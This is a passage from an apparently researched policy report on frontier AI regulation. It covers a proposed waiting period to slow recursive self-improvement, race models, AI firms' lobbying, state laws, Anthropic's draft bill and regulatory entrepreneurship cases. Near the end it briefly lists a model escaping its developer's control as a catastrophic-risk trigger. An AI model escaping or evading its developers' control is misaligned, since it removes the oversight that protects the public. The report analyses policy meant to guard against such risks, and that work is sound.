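The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment that suggests why access to the newest models could matter. Given five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

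A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow research much more than a 14-day wait. Anthropic released a new flagship about every 63 days in the year to June 2026. If each one makes research 10% faster than the last, a 14-day wait would leave researchers with the older model 22% of the time and reduce their output by about 2%. A 63-day wait would keep them one model behind permanently and reduce their output by about 9%. If each model instead made research 50% faster, the losses would be about 7% and 33%.

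A lab could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". It could also break the rule in secret, because outsiders can't see which model a researcher is using. Enforcing the speed limit would therefore require the embedded evaluators.

In September, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that labs spend on capability research, which is close to Gan's common rule. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward labs for making models safer, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Under a threshold, labs would still race, but to be the first to prove that their safeguards were good enough. That is a healthier contest if the tests are good, but labs will learn to pass poor tests without becoming much safer.

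OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a rival proposal published on the same day as Amodei's, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that it specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Without those, a lab that kept to the limits would face the same problem as the cautious firm in the two-firm table.

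### Would a common rule protect the leaders?

Anthropic has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down while it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. *Scientific American* reports a similar suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy that lets it keep racing.

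Gan's model gives some support to this worry, because a rule that slows every lab equally leaves their ranking unchanged. But Amodei is also asking for a government agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be strange if the company cared only about its lead. Either way, his motives don't determine whether the rule is a good idea, but they are a good reason for someone else to write it and for independent testers to enforce it.

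The proposal's principles on testing and embedded evaluators could entrench the leading firms, because the fixed costs are hardest on a lab that has only just reached the frontier. The speed limit could instead narrow the gap, because a leader would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model for research, while a lab too far behind for the law to cover could use its own immediately.

Gan's results complicate the question of entrenchment. When two labs race instead of three, each spends only 11% of its computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. Taken literally, this supports letting leading labs merge. But the model has no prices, so it can't be used to estimate how much customers would lose, and it leaves out the danger of so few people controlling such powerful technology.

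Gan also finds a way to slow the race without favoring the leaders. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have as much reason to slow down as under a common rule. In practice, labs would probably publish late or keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

Another objection is that governments might misuse the power to stop training, which is a serious concern after the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but an agency that can block a training run would be much more powerful than one that can only delay a product.

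Other critics doubt that there is much danger to prevent. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained on social media of a "hype train" around recursive self-improvement, according to Scientific American. If these critics are right, a common rule would mostly delay useful products. A temporary rule would limit that delay, as long as legislators let the rule expire.

### What about China?

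An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, and he welcomed the two governments' agreement to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

The size of the American lead limits how long a purely American slowdown could last before China caught up. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, and most of the measured gaps described earlier are shorter. A six-week delay fits within a lead of that size, but Gan's full common rule adds 51 months. In Gan's model, a delay of up to 12 months achieves about 40% of the full rule's reduction in risk. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so this figure doesn't count any danger from a Chinese lab that took the lead during the delay.

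In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a broader case against dropping safety rules for the sake of national security. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a lead gained this way won't last, while the dangers of weaker safeguards remain. Countries are in the same position as the firms in the two-firm table. If every country deregulates to keep up with the others, all end up less safe and none gains a lasting advantage.

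Abiri's point about short leads also counts against a long American slowdown, because a country that is only a few months ahead can delay only a few months before losing its lead. The point better supports keeping rules that cause little delay. California's SB 53, for example, has had no measurable effect on how often Anthropic releases its flagship models, so repealing it would do almost nothing to keep the United States ahead of China.

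## How do frontier firms try to change the rules, and does it work?

Frontier AI firms lobby officials, draft bills, pay for election campaigns and sometimes threaten to leave. They have often weakened or delayed rules, but they have not won what several of them want most, a federal law that overrides state AI laws (pre-emption). It is often hard to tell whether a government gave way to the firms or already agreed with them. The firms also increasingly lobby against one another.

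### What the firms spend

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Growth rates in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which draws on official disclosures, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent only about $1.2 million in the first half of 2025. The table shows spending for the first half of 2026.

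| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Little change |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Little change |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spends more on lobbying than any of the other firms. It reported spending $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

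Frontier firms spend little on lobbying relative to their size. Quartz (2026) puts Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter at $1.97 million, about what the company spends on computing in 26 minutes. The money also bought little protection. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met Commerce Department officials that quarter. Commerce forced the company's two best models offline in the same quarter.

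Election spending is far larger than lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

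The AI industry has funded political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

The anti-regulation money doesn't seem to have scared Congress away from the subject. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want an AI bill. But a super PAC can also influence legislators it never targets, if they drop a bill to avoid a fight, and election results wouldn't show that influence.

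Industry-funded trips for congressional aides are one inexpensive method. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) describes a trip to Austin where a dozen aides met executives and lobbyists from companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. Companies also sue, as Elon Musk's xAI did in December 2025 to challenge a California law on disclosing training data.

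Threatening to leave a market takes little effort, but the threat has to be believable. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Europe is a large market, so leaving it would probably have cost OpenAI more than complying.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a company changing the text of an AI bill. An early version would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer over poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and would have created a state office for frontier models. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop both provisions, and they did in August. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns.

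OpenAI opposed the bill even after the concessions, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill in September.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses Anthropic of wavering on SB 1047. It notes that Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it only hedged support, writing that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain. The institute criticizes OpenAI more harshly because Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" only 15 months before the company lobbied against the bill.

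Amodei gave his own account in a post on December 7, 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. So he wrote several alternative versions of the bill and tried to soften the other companies' opposition, which he thinks nearly worked. He also says an investor sent Anthropic mafia-style threats to make it oppose the bill outright.

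Both accounts fit the public record. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, got most of what it asked for and then supported the result without much enthusiasm. The accounts differ over whether a firmer stance from Anthropic would have helped. It probably wouldn't have, because Newsom was hearing from much larger companies and from members of his own party.

Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue minimum, so it focuses, if anything, more narrowly on the biggest developers.

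The more important differences were probably that SB 53 relies on disclosure instead of liability for disasters, and that the industry fought it less. According to Amodei, the bill's drafters had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic was neutral. He says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version that became one of the bill's sources. He has an obvious interest in blaming other companies for the law's weakness, but legislators did remove the requirement for outside audits before the final vote, which supports part of his account.

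Companies weren't the only influence on SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they favored transparency in their June 2025 report. By following that advice, he could have ended up with a similar law even if no company had lobbied him.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

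Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken New York's RAISE Act. She signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Hochul had other reasons to copy California. Companies can follow two similar laws more easily than two different ones, and the shared version was easier to defend against the federal government. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws about a week before she signed the act. Because the lobbying, California's example and the federal threat all pushed in the same direction, nobody can say how much of the 90% cut was due to the companies' lobbying.

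### Europe postpones some duties

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission refused.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties after all. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay most of them by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models, which had already taken effect.

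Frontier developers therefore gained little directly. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for hiring, lending and similar purposes, though some of them may buy more from OpenAI or Google as a result.

The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards setting out how to comply were late, and enforcing the duties without them would have created the kind of uncertainty that leads firms to postpone investments. The AI Now Institute also describes a wider shift, in which European politics had moved to the right, the Trump administration was attacking EU regulation, and the Commission had already withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

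### The attempt to override state laws

Firms have pushed hardest for federal pre-emption of state AI laws, with the least result. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, arguing that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

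Republicans tried again to override state AI laws on November 20, this time through the annual defense bill (Bullock 2025), but failed. Trump's executive order followed on December 11. The law firm DWT points out that the order itself overrides no state law. It threatens lawsuits and directs agencies to use federal funding as leverage over states. DWT expected that some states might respond by enforcing their laws less or passing fewer of them.

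By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, instead of the ten proposed earlier, and impose federal safety duties in return. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

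A new model seems to have mattered more than lobbying here. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its hacking abilities, motivated her to support the bill.

The change also fits a historical pattern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that it is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than any single federal law. On that view, the firms erred in 2025 by asking for relief from state laws without offering a federal rule in return.

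Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that even three years of pre-emption is too long, because Congress has never passed a general privacy law and states are already acting on AI. This is a strong argument against pre-emption alone, but a weaker one against a bill that also sets federal duties.

No pre-emption law had passed by early December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so any bill passed after that will probably impose stricter requirements on the firms than the one they could have secured in 2026.

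### The order Trump didn't sign

On May 21, 2026, the White House called off the signing of an executive order a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have invited AI companies to share advanced models with the government up to 90 days before public release. Participation would have been voluntary, with no licensing requirement.

According to TechRound, a British business news site, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Trump adviser David Sacks made last-minute calls opposing the order. Musk and Meta both denied being the deciding factor. Trump said he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. OpenAI supported the order, so the industry wasn't united.

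The calls may have made little difference, since Trump had opposed AI regulation for years and National Economic Council officials reportedly shared the callers' view. But the White House had already planned a ceremony, so something must have changed his mind late, and a call that morning is a plausible cause.

Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. It allowed the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, but the two periods aren't directly comparable. The 90 days ended at the public release, while the 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. The shorter period may therefore not be a large concession, and if the callers did persuade Trump, they may have gained no more than a 12-day delay.

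### Anthropic's leaked bill

A company influences legislation most directly by writing the bill's text, because a busy congressional office can copy it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been privately showing to lawmakers.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess each lab, and the lab could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

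In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Evaluators could compete for business by offering the easiest audit. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits it with better provisions on security and automated AI research.

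These terms are hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told Congress in June. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company at the time opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended most of the company's draft bill but promised to revise the part on state laws, in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the government would keep its other powers under the draft, including export controls. That partly answers the criticism that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. The Commerce Department could still have sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline, but a state court would have lost some of its power.

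Amodei went further in his December post, writing that the section on state laws was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He said he hadn't read the text because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices, not a serious attempt to pass a law. Anthropic will now support federal rules mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. His claim that he hadn't read the text is believable, given how closely he says he worked on SB 1047, but it is a poor defense because a congressional office could have used the text whether or not he had read it.

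He still defends giving courts a role. He argues that having to justify its decisions to a judge forces an agency to be rigorous. An agency that can block any model it likes doesn't have to follow a careful process and may end up approving models too easily. Mowshowitz replies that a court case is too slow when a mistake could be irreversible, and that the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterward. A law could accommodate both positions by allowing an emergency block for a few days and requiring a judge to approve anything longer.

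There is no sign that the draft changed any legislation, but it seems to have reduced trust in Anthropic among the safety advocates who had been its natural allies.

### Did the lobbying cause the changes?

Comparing a firm's requests with the final text can badly overstate its influence. Suppose firms ask for ten changes to a bill and legislators make eight, six of which they would have made anyway. Lobbying then caused only two of the changes, even though the firms got 80% of what they asked for.

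The evidence that firms influenced a rule is strongest when they requested a change, the text was then changed to match, and the people who changed it cited the request as their reason. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 meet all three conditions, and the RAISE Act meets the first two. The European delay is weaker evidence, because the late standards could explain it and lawmakers refused the part of the request that mattered most to frontier developers. Trump's order against state laws is weaker still, because he and many of the firms wanted the same thing from the start.

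Studying only bills and amendments would probably miss much of AI firms' influence on policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are experts' opinions, not measurements of what firms achieved.

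The AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 the industry's warnings about future catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that governments then developed safety standards together with the companies. The collaboration on standards is well documented, but it is harder to prove that the industry's warnings diverted attention, because many academics with no stake in an AI company were giving the same warnings.

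People also use "capture" for two opposite fears. One is that leading labs want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, which Sacks accused Anthropic of in 2025. The other is that labs get rules too weak to protect the public, which worried Wei and colleagues' experts more. The California and New York laws fit the second fear much better, because their main duties don't apply to small companies and in both states the later text was lighter than the earlier one. Amodei says he read economic theory on capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that it is real in some industries, but that using it to argue against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He is right about the first fear, at least for these two laws. But by his own account, SB 53's authors weakened a bill until a large company stopped opposing it, which is close to the second fear.

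The firms kept mandatory audits and a ban on risky releases out of these laws, and this probably matters more for their pace than the disclosure requirements that remained. Audits or a ban could have delayed some models, whereas disclosure has had no measurable effect on release dates.

But the firms don't all want the same things. Anthropic wants to keep strict controls on chip exports, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). When firms oppose each other, one of them gets its way whatever the government decides, so a victory alone is little evidence that a firm influenced the decision.

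Leading labs sometimes support stricter rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois' audit requirement before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). That weakens the idea that firms always lobby for less regulation, but both companies already pay for outside testing, so they gave up little by supporting a law that requires it.

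A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate may provide a better test. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal. Amodei says SB 53 needed a second large company to stay neutral in order to pass. If Massachusetts legislators keep the four-month requirement despite opposition from Google and OpenAI, it will be the first sign that a state can pass a strict AI law without that neutrality.

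## Should founders treat rules as fixed or as changeable?

Founders should treat a rule as fixed when they decide what to release next, because most rules take much longer to change than a lab takes to build its next model. They should treat it as changeable when they plan several years ahead. Decisions are harder when the law is unclear, because a firm that waits for certainty may lose its lead, but going ahead may harm people who never agreed to the risk.

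### Four ways to respond to a rule

| Posture | What the firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Follows the rule and plans around its cost | Anthropic published a separate safety framework for California's SB 53 |
| Arrange the business around it | Changes its product, structure or location so that the rule doesn't apply | Meta's Llama 4 license gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU |
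| Work to change it | Lobbies, campaigns or goes to court | Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 |
| Prepare for a stricter one | Gets ready for a rule that doesn't exist yet | A lab leaves a spare month in its schedule in case officials ask for a review |

Firms treat a rule as fixed when they comply with it or arrange their business around it, and as changeable when they work to change it or prepare for a stricter one.

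One firm can take all four postures toward the same rule. Suppose a European privacy law makes a chatbot risky to launch. The developer could obey the law in its own app and launch first through its API, where more of the duties fall on its customers. It could also ask the EU to amend the law, and build better tools for deleting personal data in case the law gets stricter.

Companies can often work around a rule legally, but the workaround may not last. Chinese labs rented American chips in other Asian countries because US export controls allowed it, but the US government restricted those rentals too in November 2026.

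### Businesses that depend on changing the law

Some companies enter a business that the law doesn't clearly allow and plan to change the law as they grow. Barry and Pollman (2016) named this practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, where they define a regulatory entrepreneur as a company that makes changing the law a major part of its business plan. Most corporate lobbying instead protects a business that is already legal. American carmakers, for example, have long opposed fuel-efficiency rules, but they weren't founded to repeal those rules.

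The definition applies to a line of business, not a whole company. Google needed new laws for its self-driving cars but not for its search engine, and it persuaded California, Nevada and other states to allow tests on public roads.

The companies that Barry and Pollman studied often launch first and argue later that existing rules never covered their product. They try to grow "too big to ban", so that banning them would anger too many voters. They also ask their customers to lobby for them and, like other companies, hire lobbyists and former officials.

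Uber used all of these tactics. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop operating, the company sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them complained. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York, Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years, whereas the city had raised its number of taxi licenses from about 12,000 to 13,000 over 75 years.

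Barry and Pollman point out that a company gains as much from a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a law as from an amendment to it, so Uber didn't always need a new law.

### Would this work for a frontier lab?

Barry and Pollman also describe the conditions that favor this strategy. The table applies them to Uber and to a frontier AI firm.

| Condition | Uber | Frontier AI firm |
|---|---|---|
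| It can add users quickly | Yes, at almost no cost | Partly, because every user needs computing power |
| It can mobilize its users | Yes, through its app | Yes for its own chatbot, but not for people who use its model inside another company's software |
| Its users would fight for it | Many riders, and drivers who needed the income | Many like the product, but most could switch to a rival's model |
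| Penalties are light | Mostly fines | Small fines under state safety laws, but possible prosecution under export law |
| The rules are local | Mostly city and state rules | Some state laws, but copyright and export rules are federal |
| Politicians decide, not judges | Usually | Judges decide copyright cases, and security officials decide export controls |
| It has little to lose | Yes, as a start-up | No, because it already has a large legal business |

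A large user base helps an AI firm, because a politician who banned all chatbots would hear from millions of people. But most rules restrict one model or one company, so users can switch to another instead of complaining. When Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI restored access by changing its notices and settings, not by getting Italy to change the law.

To grow too big to ban, a company must also move faster than the government. Uber could fill a city with cars before officials had finished debating. But the US government forced Fable 5 offline within hours, even though hundreds of millions of people had access to it. National-security powers don't require a public hearing, so users have no time to object.

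Founders also have more reason to treat a rule as fixed when breaking it could send them to prison. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and Barry and Pollman report that mobile payment companies have been more careful as a result. An executive who ignored an export-control letter could face criminal charges too.

Federal courts have been the worst place for founders to rely on popularity to change the rules, because it is of little use there. Napster, the music-sharing service, gained users from the publicity when record companies sued it, but those users couldn't help it in court, and it went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, also went bankrupt after losing at the Supreme Court. A federal case isn't hopeless, since the makers of video recorders won at the Supreme Court.

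The possibility of severe harm is the most important difference between Uber and a frontier lab. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, advised start-ups to go ahead in legal gray areas if their product is valuable enough. But he limited this advice to businesses that aren't doing something egregious, such as killing people. A lab whose model might help someone carry out a major cyberattack can't be sure it meets that condition.

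The strategy is therefore a poor fit for training and releasing frontier models, but a much better fit for some companies that build products on those models. A start-up offering cheap AI legal advice, for example, would mostly face state licensing rules, have sympathetic customers, and usually be able to compensate them for its mistakes.

### Why treat a rule as fixed?

A company that obeys only the laws it agrees with is putting its judgment above that of elected lawmakers, and it profits from deciding in its own favor. The habit can also spread beyond the laws the company disagrees with. Uber started by flouting taxi rules, but Barry and Pollman report that it also broke Portland's lobbying rules and falsely told its New York drivers that the city barred them from also working for Lyft. This habit would be especially dangerous in an AI lab, because the public relies on the lab to report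 problems that outsiders can't see.

Firms also need to predict what their rivals will do. In the two-firm race described earlier, a common rule works only if each firm expects the other to obey it. A lab with a reputation for ignoring inconvenient rules would give its rivals a reason to speed up.

Breaking a rule can also hurt people who had no say in the decision. Customers can show that they like a company's product, but they can't consent on behalf of anyone else. Barry and Pollman imagine a town whose voters support looser limits on water pollution because most of the harm falls on cities downstream. AI could create the same problem on a much larger scale. A powerful model benefits the people who use it, but someone could use it to attack people who may never have used it themselves.

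### Why treat a rule as changeable?

AI rules go out of date quickly. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. A founder who assumed this gap was permanent would be planning badly, because California's legislators could close it. Treating rules as changeable therefore includes planning for them to get stricter.

Some rules also protect established companies more than the public. Many American states make carmakers sell through independent dealers. These laws survived for more than 50 years because dealers gain a lot from them, while each buyer loses too little to fight them politically. Tesla needed to sell directly and won exceptions in several states. But New Jersey's exception covered essentially only Tesla, so a firm that fights a bad rule may fix it only for itself.

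Often nobody can know what an unclear law means until someone tests it, because courts decide actual disputes. If every developer had waited for a court's approval before training on copyrighted text, no court would have had a case to decide.

Founders can lawfully try to improve a rule, and lawmakers often need technical help. If responsible founders never ask for changes, lawmakers will hear mostly from irresponsible ones.

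The arguments for treating rules as fixed and for treating them as changeable are mostly compatible, because a founder can obey the current law while asking for a better one. They conflict when the law is unclear and the founder doesn't know what obeying it would involve.

### Advocacy, legal doubt and knowing violation

Lawful advocacy means trying to change a rule while obeying it. Acting under real legal doubt means going ahead on an honest, defensible reading of the law, knowing that a court might disagree. A knowing violation means doing something the firm understands to be illegal, and doing it because the firm expects a net benefit.

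Barry and Pollman note that a motivated entrepreneur can often manufacture a legal gray area by claiming that lawmakers never had the new product in mind. To test whether the doubt is real, one can ask whether independent lawyers found the firm's reading of the law plausible before launch, whether the firm would be willing to describe its plan to the regulator, and whether it could compensate the people it harmed if it turned out to be wrong. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city. A firm that does this can no longer claim that it didn't know the regulator's view.

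### Anthropic's pirated books

Anthropic's use of books was legally uncertain in some respects and much closer to a knowing violation in others. In 2021 and 2022, the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books that it knew were pirated, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the copies.

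In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project. He contacted publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Instead, the company spent many millions of dollars on print books, often used copies. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

Three authors sued Anthropic that August. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had bought. But he held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic therefore won on the unsettled legal question and lost on conduct that had already worried people inside the company. It agreed to settle in August 2025, so the piracy claims never went to a jury.

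The settlement cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit. It provides about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual minimum award, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, so it had been taking a small risk of ruin as well as a large risk of an expensive settlement.

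Even at $20 a copy, buying the seven million books from the start would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the $1.5 billion settlement. But buying and scanning them would have taken longer, and Anthropic was a new company with little money in 2021. By late 2026, the settlement equaled only about two weeks of its spending on computing, so an author could reasonably doubt that it will deter the next lab.

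According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, authors could expect the first payments in the week of November 23, 2026, more than five years after the first downloads. Owners who hadn't registered their copyright in time got nothing. The settlement leaves Anthropic open to claims about Claude's outputs and about anything the company did from August 25, 2025 onward. According to Writer Beware, 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits.

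### xAI's gas turbines

A large data center can need more electricity than the local grid can supply at short notice, so xAI installed gas turbines at its sites in and around Memphis. It began running turbines at the first site in 2024 without an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need one. The county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

The larger dispute is over a site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines there to power its Colossus 2 data center, as Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Nitrogen oxides irritate the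 lungs and help form smog, and formaldehyde can cause cancer.

On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's turbine lawsuit against xAI and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The federal government took xAI's side. It asked the court to let it join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss the suit (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The judge refused in October (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

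This case qualifies Barry and Pollman's point that a promise not to enforce a law is as good as an amendment. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, so xAI could be sued even with the president's support. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that communities can fall back on such suits when regulators fail to act. A founder who relies on friendly officials should check who else can enforce the rule.

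xAI also told an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny. This is a variation on growing too big to ban, in which the company makes itself too important to the government to shut down. It may work better than a petition from users, but it depends on staying in favor, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

xAI's choice could still turn out to be profitable, because a few extra months with a huge data center are very valuable in a close race. The possible penalty is also large. The Clean Air Act allows fines of more than $100,000 a day for each violation, so 30 unlawful turbines running for a year could in theory cost over $1 billion if a court counted each one separately. But a fine wouldn't undo the harm to anyone whose health had suffered, whereas money can compensate an author fairly well.

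### Cruise's lost permit

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to operate. In August 2023, California regulators allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the city's objections. On October 2, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

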